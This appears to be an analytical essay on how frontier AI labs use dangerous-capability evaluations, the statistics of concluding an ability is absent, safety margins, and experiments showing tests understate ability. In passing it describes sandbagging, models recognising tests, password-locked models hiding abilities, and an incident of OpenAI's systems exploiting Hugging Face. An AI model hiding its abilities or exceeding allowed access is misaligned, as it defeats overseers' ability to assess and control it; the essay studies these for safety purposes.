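# When AI Danger Tests Are Read as Permission to Release

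## How a test result becomes permission to release

Companies that build the most capable AI models run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test for abilities that could do great damage, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without a human operator. The same companies publish safety frameworks, which set thresholds of ability and state what the company will do when a model reaches one: add protections, hold back the release or stop training. California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all build on such frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI.

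Models that fall short of a threshold get less attention than models that reach one. A report of "below the threshold" means that testers did not get the model to do certain tasks. Managers may read it as sufficient reason to continue training and release the model, and so may move faster than they would have dared to without the test.

### One test from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to know whether a new model can find security flaws in software. Its testers write 20 small practice programs and hide one flaw in each. Exploiting the flaw makes the program print a secret word, so the scoring needs no judgement. The testers give the model a way to run code and five attempts at each program, and it recovers the word from 6 of the 20. The developer had set the alarm level at 12 before the test, so the testers write "below threshold", and the managers approve the release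 without the extra monitoring they had planned for a more capable model.

The alarm level of 12 only stands in for the threshold, which is a written description of something a model could do in the world. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the most serious cybersecurity threshold describes a model that can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human help. Nobody can safely test that in full, so developers use proxy tasks and choose a score they think corresponds to the real ability. OpenAI calls such a score an indicative threshold. It runs automated tests first and can follow them with slower work such as expert probing or laboratory studies.

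Suppose a second team tests the same model with a debugger, better instructions and 50 attempts per program, and the model recovers 13 words. The first team did too little elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. If the model had reached the threshold, the first report was a false negative.

A rule-out is the claim that test results are good enough to exclude a dangerous ability, which is a stronger claim than reporting a low score. An evaluator who observes that "the model solved 6 of 20" and concludes that "this model cannot seriously help an attacker" has made a rule-out. OpenAI writes that it regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. This caution is sensible, but it makes a rule-out harder to justify, because a model's true ability may be above the threshold even when the lower bound is below it. OpenAI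 says that it takes this uncertainty into account, but it still has to judge how far the true ability might exceed the lower bound.

### If this ability, then these protections

Anthropic (2026) describes the logic of its framework as a set of if-then commitments, under which a developer must have specified protections in place if a model passes a specified level of ability. The form dates from 2023. That September, Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safety and security measures (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2025). OpenAI first published its framework that December, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The version list for Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* begins in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation nonprofit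 METR, later counted twelve developers with such policies.

These protections, called safeguards, include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use, restricting access to it, and guarding its files against theft. All three companies have revised their frameworks. The comparison below uses OpenAI's text of April 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

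| Developer | If a model tests below the thresholds | If a model reaches a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | The company deems the risk acceptable for further development and deployment. | Before outside release, an internal body must find the remaining risk acceptable. At the higher, "critical" levels it also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is under control. The model's files need adequate security. |
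| OpenAI | An internal Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action, or may ask for deeper tests. | At "High", the company needs security controls during development and safeguards before release. At "Critical", it needs safeguards during development too, and must halt until it has specified them. |
| Anthropic | The policy has no automatic release clause. Regular Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model, whatever its score. | The company applies its own planned protections. It also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, which it does not promise to meet alone. |

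Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a formal clearance. Google's stated reason is that a model below every level "should not possess the capabilities" needed for a substantial contribution to severe harm. The clause covers only the framework's own risks, and Google has other safety practices for the rest. Within that scope, the clause treats a measurement of capability as a judgment about risk. At Anthropic, a low score is one input among several, because executives have to explain in each Risk Report whether the benefits of the company's models justify the risks. Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving models that could automate much of AI research: when it has a clear lead over everyone else, and when all its competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk.

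One negative result can also cover more than one model. OpenAI ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a smaller or adapted version of a model already rated below High, unless it has reason to expect a significant jump in ability. Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment for a later version only if the model is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the original case for release. Both rules avoid a great deal of redundant testing, but an error in the first assessment can carry over to the later models that rely on it.

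A developer may still release a model above a threshold if the marginal risk is low, meaning that the release adds little to the danger from other available models and sources. Google DeepMind reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a rival's public model is equally capable and poorly protected. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that it rigorously confirms that this has happened, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk, announces the change and stays more protective than the rival. Anthropic requires approval from its board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside oversight body, when a marginal-risk argument plays a major part in a decision. A developer that releases a capable model because a test missed its dangerous capabilities therefore changes the baseline against which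 competitors measure the risk of their own models.

### The steps between a failed task and a shipped model

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Developers list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, try to get the model to do the tasks, and act if it succeeds. If it fails, they tacitly infer that the model is unlikely to be dangerous and so is safe to deploy. That inference takes five steps when spelled out.

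1. *The model failed the tasks, so it cannot do them.* This assumes adequate elicitation. It also assumes that the model did not underperform on purpose, a behaviour known as sandbagging.
2. *It cannot do the tasks, so it cannot do the dangerous thing they stand for.* This assumes that anyone who can do the real thing can also do the proxy. In the invented test, the model had to discover flaws. An attacker who needs help only with exploiting flaws that are already public could do harm with a model that scored zero.
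3. *It cannot do the dangerous things on the list, so it can do nothing severely dangerous.* This assumes that the list is complete.
4. *It is not dangerous today, so it will not be dangerous while people are using it.* This assumes that no later tool, prompting method or round of cheap training will carry it over the threshold.
5. *It poses no severe danger, so the company may release it.* No test can establish this one. It is a decision that no other reason for waiting weighs enough.

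Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, judge the assumptions behind the first three steps differently for different dangers. For misuse by people, they think developers may be able to justify the assumptions, for instance by giving testers an advantage over attackers: testers could retrain a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. When a model acts on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, so testers would have to get close to the true limit of its ability. Barnett and Thiergart currently see no way to show that testers have done so. They would still run the tests, but would not let a developer use them to argue that a system is safe until the developer has stated and justified its assumptions.

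Developers have a partial answer to the fourth step. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, intended to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. This works if ability grows gradually enough between assessments. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that anyone can currently guarantee a wide enough gap between the alert threshold and the critical level.

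For some years this inference was the main argument for release. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. Lawrence Chan of METR also said, in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, that developers implicitly relied on low scores to justify safety. Chan expected the argument to shift from what models cannot do at all to what they cannot do while closely monitored.

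The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. If a rule required such safeguards only when testers had found a threshold ability, the same uncertainty could allow a developer to release a model without them.

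Negative findings still matter after a model has passed the first thresholds. OpenAI rated both models it launched on November 17, 2026 Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical ability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also reached High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, while GPT-6.2 Sol did not. A High rating in biology is also a finding that the model has not reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI would have to stop development until it had specified suitable safeguards.

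### Four claims and three accounts

The complaint that danger tests hasten danger combines four claims. The first is that the results can be wrong, the second is that developers treat them as clearance, and the third is that clearance speeds up development. The fourth is that the effect grows when several rivals accept the same test as valid (a jointly recognised evaluation), because each can see that the others also feel free to go ahead.

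These claims need different kinds of evidence, and evidence for one barely supports the next. If nobody relied on the tests, they could miss half of all dangerous abilities without causing extra haste. A company might write a clearance clause into its framework and still release on the day it had already planned. The direction of the fourth claim is the least certain, because a shared test could also reassure rivals that they don't need to hurry.

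A rival view is that the tests mainly restrain companies, which without them would release models anyway, with fewer protections. The best recent evidence for this comes from OpenAI. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, then in development, and that it was pausing any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The new monitoring alone used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

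Those are real sacrifices, and a company that only wanted paperwork would not choose them. But the test result was only part of the reason for the slowdown. OpenAI also cited rapid progress in its research and an incident in which its systems had exploited Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had paused some work immediately after that incident. It is hard to say how much the evaluation alone would have slowed the company.

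The other rival account is that the tests have little influence in either direction. On this account, companies release when competition and product plans call for it, then cite the evaluation as a reason. The frameworks do not rule this out. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. Google DeepMind can move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. AI Lab Watch's blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure the company had to be that the safeguards worked. Anthropic, however, lists among its policy's past successes the pressure it put on staff to get difficult safety work done. That is some evidence of influence, though it is a company's verdict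 on its own policy.

How plans change after a test result would distinguish the three accounts. If the tests are mainly a brake, worrying or unclear results should delay releases or add safeguards, and reassuring ones should leave the schedule unchanged. If the tests have little influence, the release date and safeguards should stay the same whatever the testers find. If they work as clearance, a reassuring result should bring forward a release or the next training run, or lead managers to drop protections they had been preparing. The most useful records would therefore be the internal schedules and planned safeguards from before and after the test. A developer could both slow down after bad results and speed up after good ones, and the question would then be which effect is larger.

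Public release dates are poor evidence of whether a danger rating delays a release. The two GPT-6.2 models launched on the same day despite different self-improvement ratings, but that doesn't show that such ratings have no effect on timing. In OpenAI's framework, a High rating for self-improvement calls for security controls that the models' cyber and biology ratings already required, so it added no requirement that could have delayed the launch.

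A correlation between reassuring results and quick releases would not show that the results caused the releases either, because release schedules can also shape testing. OpenAI, for example, said in 2025 that it needed more automated tests because it was releasing better models more often.

Going faster after a negative result may also be the right response. If a model lacks a dangerous ability, delay deprives people of useful work it could do, and heavy monitoring uses computing power and engineers' time that could go to a model that needs them. A developer who relies on an accurate result and moves on has used the test as intended. Speed itself may still do harm, for example by pushing rivals to hurry. Otherwise, the case against going faster depends on how often models that pass the test are in fact dangerous.

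## What a failure to find danger proves

The chance that a model is dangerous despite passing a test depends on how likely the danger was beforehand and how often the test misses it. The score measures neither. Repeated failures do put an upper limit on the model's success rate at the tested tasks, but with a few dozen attempts that limit is loose.

### A test for absence

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a claim that it cannot do the task has to include a success rate. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will fail 60 times in a row about 94% of the time.

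In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi turn the claim of absence into a one-sided hypothesis test. The developer picks a safety threshold, p0, a success rate that would be too high. The testers run n independent trials and count k successes. They start by assuming that the model's true success rate, p, is at least p0. They may conclude that p is below p0 only if k or fewer successes would be very unlikely under that assumption, usually with a chance of 5% or less.

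A model that succeeds at rate p0 fails n trials in a row with probability (1 − p0)^n. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p0 gives the highest success rate that the testers cannot exclude, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a formula that appears in *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026). After 60 trials without a success, that rate is 4.9%. Excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a success, and excluding 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956, as Kaur (2026) also calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

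Suppose the developer sets p0 at 5% and runs 60 trials. The last row of this table shows the same test in the opposite direction.

| Successes in 60 trials | Conclusion at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The success rate is below 5%. |
| 1 to 6 | None. The rate could be on either side of 5%. |
| 7 or more | The success rate is above 5%. |

A manager who reads "not shown to be dangerous" as "shown not to be dangerous" treats the middle row like the top one. Four successes in 60 is an observed rate of nearly 7%, but the true rate could still be above or below 5%.

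Small tests also often fail safe models. A model with a true success rate of 1%, one-fifth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 60 trials without a success. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore derive power curves, which show how many trials a test needs to clear such a model reliably. They applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. This does not show whether the models had the abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also asks for assessments that account for statistical uncertainty, so the standard already has some support within the industry.

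Sequential testing can avoid some of the extra trials. Testers update a score after every trial and stop when it crosses a preset threshold. If they are comparing a 5% success rate with a 1% rate, each failure raises the odds in favor of 1% by about 4%, and a single success cancels about 39 failures. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that this method gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent.

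Testing many abilities raises the number of trials needed again. If ten abilities all sit exactly at p0, and each has an independent 5% risk of a false "absent", the chance of at least one false "absent" is 40%. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of abilities. For ten abilities, excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 then takes 5,296 clean trials per ability instead of 2,995.

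These counts all assume independent trials. If the 60 trials are five attempts at each of 12 programs, a model that fails a program once will probably fail it again. Kaur's rough correction is to divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per program and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike those attempts are. At ρ = 0.5, the 60 trials count as 20, and the limit rises from 4.9% to about 14%.

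### What a 4.9% success rate is worth to an attacker

By the formula the testers used, an attacker whose model succeeds 4.9% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success in 60 independent tries. In 1,000 tries, the attacker can expect 49 successes. Even if the success rate is only 1 in 1,000, an attacker who makes 5,000 attempts has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A clean test is therefore weak evidence of safety against attackers who can try many more times than the testers did.

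How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Someone attacking software can often run thousands of attempts cheaply and see at once which one worked. Someone trying to make a pathogen might spend weeks on each attempt, and might not be able to tell the model's one good set of instructions from the bad ones, so a 4.9% success rate would be much less useful to them. The 4.9% is the highest rate the testers could not rule out, and the true rate may be zero.

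### From a clean score to a chance of danger

A clean score alone isn't enough to calculate the probability that a model is dangerous. In an invented example, experts give a model a 30% chance of being dangerous before testing. The test misses 40% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 10% of safe ones.

Out of 1,000 such models, 300 are dangerous, and 120 of those pass. Of the 700 safe ones, 630 pass. So 120 of the 750 models that pass, or 16%, are dangerous. The test is useful because it cuts the risk from 30% to 16%. But if a developer clears five such models and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them is dangerous is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. Tests that share a blind spot would tend to fail together, so their errors would not be independent.

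The chance of danger that remains after a pass depends heavily on the test's miss rate and the experts' starting estimate. It falls to about 2% if the test misses only 5% of dangerous models, or if the miss rate stays at 40% but the experts start from a 5% chance of danger. In the second case the release may well be reasonable, but most of the reassurance comes from what the experts already believed. If they start from 60%, as they might for a stronger model, a pass on the original test leaves a 40% chance of danger. A developer that keeps the same test as its models improve therefore gets less reassurance from each pass.

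Whether 16% is low enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Kaur derives the rule that a model should be released only if the odds of danger are no higher than the harm from a needless delay divided by the harm from a missed danger. At 16%, release is justified only if missing a danger is at most about five times as bad as delaying for nothing. If it is 100 times as bad, the remaining chance of danger has to fall to about 1%. With the other inputs unchanged, the test could then miss only about 2% of dangerous models.

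Kaur also argues against dismissing clean results altogether. Kaur discusses tests of whether models give harmful answers, rather than whether they have dangerous abilities, but the same mathematics applies. If one model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests and another to 0.5%, the safer model is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 requests without a harmful answer. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so a clean result is much weaker evidence of safety. Using assumed rates like these, Kaur judged that eight test suites, the largest with 2,100 items, were adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

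Better testers can help more than extra requests. In another of Kaur's invented cases, a skilled attacker's campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then favours safety by 9 to 1. Matching that evidence would take about 4,400 failed fixed requests if each had a 0.1% chance of succeeding against a dangerous model and a 0.05% chance against a safe one. The whole campaign counts as a single trial because each prompt depends on the replies before it.

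Evaluators still have to check whether the campaign catches 90% of dangerous models. The direct way is to run a positive control, which means applying the same procedure to a model known to have the ability and counting how often the procedure reveals it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether the procedure misses 5% of dangerous models or 40%. Even a good control can mislead if the model under test recognises that it is being tested and the control model does not.

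### What more trials cannot supply

The statistics apply only to the model tested, with the tools and instructions it was given, on the tasks it was set. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives an example of how much those tasks can differ from the harm itself. Testers can't watch an amateur build a bioweapon with AI, but they can give the model a multiple-choice exam on how to synthesise a pathogen. Three thousand wrong answers would give a very precise estimate of the model's exam performance, but they would be evidence about the weapon only if a model that fails the exam could not help anyone build one.

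In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart list the assumptions needed to fill this gap. The table gives the main ones, including those a developer must make for a clean result today to cover further training.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Can a developer justify it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The testers have considered every relevant route to harm. | An attacker, or the model itself, finds another one. | Perhaps for human misuse, with expert help. Much harder for a model acting on its own. |
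| A model must be able to do the proxy task before it can do the dangerous one. | There is a way to do the dangerous task without that skill. | Perhaps for misuse. For a model acting alone, it is unclear how. |
| The testers draw out enough of the model's ability. | Someone else has better tools or methods, or the model holds back. | Perhaps for misuse, if testers have advantages over attackers. For a model acting alone, it is unclear how. |
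| Weaker warning abilities appear before dangerous ones. | Both appear together, or the warning never comes. | Not at present. |
| The gap between warning and danger is wide enough to catch. | Ability jumps between two assessments. | Not at present. |
| The developer tracks everything that raises ability and forecasts its effect. | A new training method beats the forecast. | Tracking may be feasible. The forecasts have no track record. |

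The UK's AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* offers a way to make the first assumption more manageable, which is to concentrate testing on the easiest routes to harm, on the grounds that a model that fails at those will very probably fail at harder ones. This works if what is easy for people is also easy for models. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this is true of AI systems acting on their own, which might reach a dangerous result in ways a human wouldn't and without the skills that the proxy measures.

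For misuse, the third assumption depends on how testers compare with attackers. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* uses the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists, so the terrorists probably cannot get anything from a model that the contractors cannot. When outside researchers publish better methods, both groups can read about them, so the contractors can keep up by repeating their tests with those methods.

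That argument is convincing for lone amateurs but weaker for states. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a state may have more expertise than the testers, and that the extent of its expertise is classified. 100 contractors also cannot match the whole research community once a developer has published a model's files. If somebody steals the files, testers lose their special advantages, such as access to a version without safety training, so a developer that relies on those advantages needs good security as well as good tests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires its signatories to use elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers.

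Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that current tests cannot set any upper bound on a model's ability. For instance, a model that is partly competent at several components of a dangerous task might pick up the missing pieces from material in a conversation. Their claim is compatible with the 4.9% limit, because that limit covers success under the testers' procedure, and a better procedure can raise the success rate without any change to the model.

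Safety engineers object to the form of the argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize AI safety cases for presenting a system as safe because its developer cannot find problems at deployment. In aerospace, they write, systems are safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and testing is one step among many. They warn of "paper safety", where a safety document merely confirms a decision.

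AI developers can reply that they do not design a model's abilities one by one, as an engineer designs the parts of an engine, so they have to discover by testing much of what an engineer would know from the design. That is partly fair, but they do choose the training data. A developer that leaves dangerous biology out of the data has a reason, independent of the test, to expect a low score. In the worked example, that would lower the 30% starting chance, which extra trials cannot do.

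### How much error a safety margin can absorb

The usual way to allow for an imperfect test is to set its threshold well below the level of ability that would be dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, suggests testing easier versions of the dangerous task. A model that can manage only a simple hacking exercise is far from able to carry out a real cyberattack alone, so the test can be somewhat wrong without anyone coming to harm.

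This works only if A + e + g < D, where A is the alarm level, D is the level at which the danger begins, e is how far the test understates the model's ability, and g is how much ability the model may gain before the next test, including from tools that people invent after its release. The EU code, as it appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for a margin of this kind. Developers must allow for under-elicitation, later improvements and the past accuracy of similar assessments. They must also report the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. The code does not specify the margin's size, but requires it to be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

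Suppose real danger begins at 18 in the invented test, which has 20 practice programs and an alarm level of 12. Better elicitation added seven programs to the first team's result. If the test always understates ability by seven, a model that scores 6 can really solve 13, well short of danger, while a model that scores 11 can solve 18. Both get the same report, "below threshold". This is why the AI Security Institute writes that confidence in an inability argument should decrease as results approach the threshold. A developer that publishes only a pass leaves out how close the model came to the threshold.

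Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model the margin formally. They rank tests by the severity of the danger each can detect and take the most severe danger found as the estimate. They assume a test can miss an ability but never falsely detect one, so the estimate is either too low or exactly right. If the tests have a constant sensitivity r, an AI model whose ability is d units past the alarm level goes unnoticed with probability e^(−rd), where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. With a margin of three units, the chance that an AI model reaches the danger level unnoticed is 5% if r = 1 and 22% if r = 0.5.

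In this model, only tests for dangers between the alarm level and an AI system's true level can reveal that the system has passed the alarm level. A developer that sets an early alarm but builds no harder tests gains nothing from setting it early. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting investment between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also say competition between laboratories is one reason developers may not build good tests or act on the results. The model puts all dangers on a single scale, so its percentages are best taken as illustrations.

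A safety margin fails outright if the dangerous ability appears without the expected warning sign, or if one improvement in tools produces both at once. It also fails if a model deliberately underperforms on the test, because a more capable model could understate its ability by more and keep its score just below the alarm threshold.

Faster training also uses up the margin. In the formula, g depends on how much ability a model gains between tests. If a clean result encourages a company to train faster on the same testing schedule, g grows, and the margin that justified the result may no longer be enough. Even a new test can leave little room above the best models' scores. Lab-Bench, a set of biology tasks, came out in July 2024. By that September, Transformer reported, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access.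 A score that close to the experts' leaves the exercise with little power to show that a later model is safe, though it doesn't make a model dangerous.

Frequent testing keeps g small. Redwood Research proposes repeating the assessment as methods improve. This works as long as the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw it. Developers can't withdraw a model whose files are already public, so such a model needs a margin wide enough to cover every later improvement in tools and training.

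Wide margins are also easiest to show for weak models. *Safety Cases* rates this kind of argument as strong for systems far from danger but rates its scalability as poor, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

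## Experiments on how far tests understate ability

The necessary safety margin depends partly on how much the test understates the model's ability. Researchers estimate that gap by testing the same model twice, the second time with better tools, more attempts, more computing power or some further training. The second score was nearly double the first in some experiments and barely different in others.

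### The first measurements

In 2023, most of the evidence came from papers that each introduced one improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) gathered these results in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, without running experiments of their own. To compare the improvements, they asked how much more computing power training would need to produce the same gain. If an improved model trained with computing power C performs as well as a plain model trained with C′, the improvement has a "compute-equivalent gain" of C′/C.

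Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed helped as much as a more than 5-fold increase in the computing power used for training, and some helped as much as a more than 20-fold increase. Toolformer, a fairly small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. On one set of maths problems, generating 100 answers and letting a second program pick the best helped more than a 26-fold increase in training computing power would have, though it made each answer about 200 times as expensive. Any further training an improvement needed usually cost less than 1% of the original training run, so people with far less money than the developer could add abilities that the developer's test had missed. Each estimate applies to one kind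 of task, and Davidson and colleagues did not have high confidence in any single figure.

Measuring how much the better method still missed requires a positive control, which here means a model with a hidden ability of known size. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built one in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained small models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Then they tried to recover the ability without the password and compared the result with the models' score when given the password.

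Further training recovered most of the hidden ability. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths problems, a single good worked example was often enough, while a multiple-choice exam needed a few hundred. When many of the examples were wrong, adding more did not bring the models up to their true level. Training by trial and reward also worked in many cases, provided the researchers could recognise a good answer and had passable examples to start from. Further training is therefore least dependable where a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the examples. An ability that researchers hid deliberately may also be easier to recover than one that a test misses for some other reason.

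### More attempts and bigger budgets

In many tests, a model now works for hours on a task with several stages. To control costs, testers cap the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that the model can read and write. Until late 2025, this cap rarely mattered in cybersecurity tests, because most models soon got stuck and more tokens did not help them.

Models released around November 2025 began to make good use of inference budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post by the AI Security Institute (AISI) on joint work with the security company Irregular. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. The recent models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after passing 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number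 of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a difference that could move it across a threshold.

An average attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost AISI about $10, a small sum for an attacker. Testers pay much more because they need many tasks and several attempts at each. AISI and Irregular ran enough attempts to show that success rises with the budget, but too few to estimate the success rates precisely.

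A larger token budget also makes the best models appear more advanced. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published later in 2026, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the leading models' time horizon on cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours. AISI reports elsewhere that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had success rates close to 100% on the longest tasks even at the lower cap, so these tasks can no longer measure how much more those models could do.

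The cap has such a large effect because the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a person would need. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also found that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do. A developer that repeats last year's test with the same budget may therefore understate the new model's ability by more than it understated the old one's, and be too confident that little has changed.

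Hacking could be a special case, because a model can often check whether an attack has worked. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested subjects other than hacking, using six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They used the same software for every model and ran each task ten times, with up to 100 tasks per subject. In half the runs they told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half they told it only that the answer had been saved. The table compares the top of the usual budget range with the budget in the experiment.

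| Test | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Budget in the experiment | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | Tasks at a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
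| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains in the two software tests are weak evidence that budgets don't matter there, because the usual budgets were already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two tests between 1 million and 10 million tokens, and nearly all of that gain comes before the usual upper limits. HealthBench is stronger evidence that a larger budget doesn't always help. Its scores barely rose when the budget grew more than 600-fold, although a different setup might have produced larger gains. The mathematics result comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

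Letting a model submit more than one answer raised scores in all five subjects, by between 6 and 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it wasn't told. Part of this gain would be useless to someone who couldn't recognise a correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any submission was right. When they counted only the first or the last, success rates fell in most subjects.

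Ten short attempts can also achieve more than one long attempt with the same total budget. When McFadyen and colleagues split the budget this way, the average score rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath, where three of the newer models did worse. Testers who want to see a model's best performance may therefore have to try several ways of using the same budget.

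### The software around the model

A model can't run a program or open a file without a harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools, keeps track of earlier steps and lets it try again after an error. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that the harness can determine whether an ability appears in a test. For example, GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated cyberattacks when the harness condensed the earlier part of a long session while keeping the important details. Testing without this feature would have understated the model's ability, though OpenAI does not say by how much.

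OpenAI wants testers to choose the harness based on what they intend to claim. They should use the same setup for both models when the goal is a fair comparison. To claim that a model lacks an ability, they need the strongest setup that a capable user could plausibly build, and they should report the score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the budget runs out. A low score from a standard harness is therefore poor grounds for clearing a model for release.

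AISI staff spent two weeks improving the harness (the instructions, tools and structure) around one leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Reaching a 25% success rate with the improved harness took about 13% of the tokens needed with an unoptimised one. An attacker with a good harness could therefore need much less computing power than a basic test suggests.

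*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes a much larger gap that came to light in December 2025. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that compares AI agents, had tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. The model scored 42% with the project's standard harness. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming harness, and it scored 78%. Manual checks found eight tasks on which the automatic grader had rejected correct answers and one task that was impossible. Fixing these raised the score to 95%. Nobody had noticed most of these errors when the best models scored around 20%, because few models got far enough to expose them.

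A developer's harness isn't always better. Claude Opus 4.1, an earlier model, scored almost 10 points lower in Claude Code than in the project's harness. METR (2026) compared Claude Code with its own simple harness on a set of mostly software tasks, again using Opus 4.5. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code came out ahead 50.7% of the time, which is no better than chance. Quadrupling the token budget hardly changed the result. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex harness beat METR's in only 14.5% of the samples. METR notes that people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, whereas its tests ran without a user.

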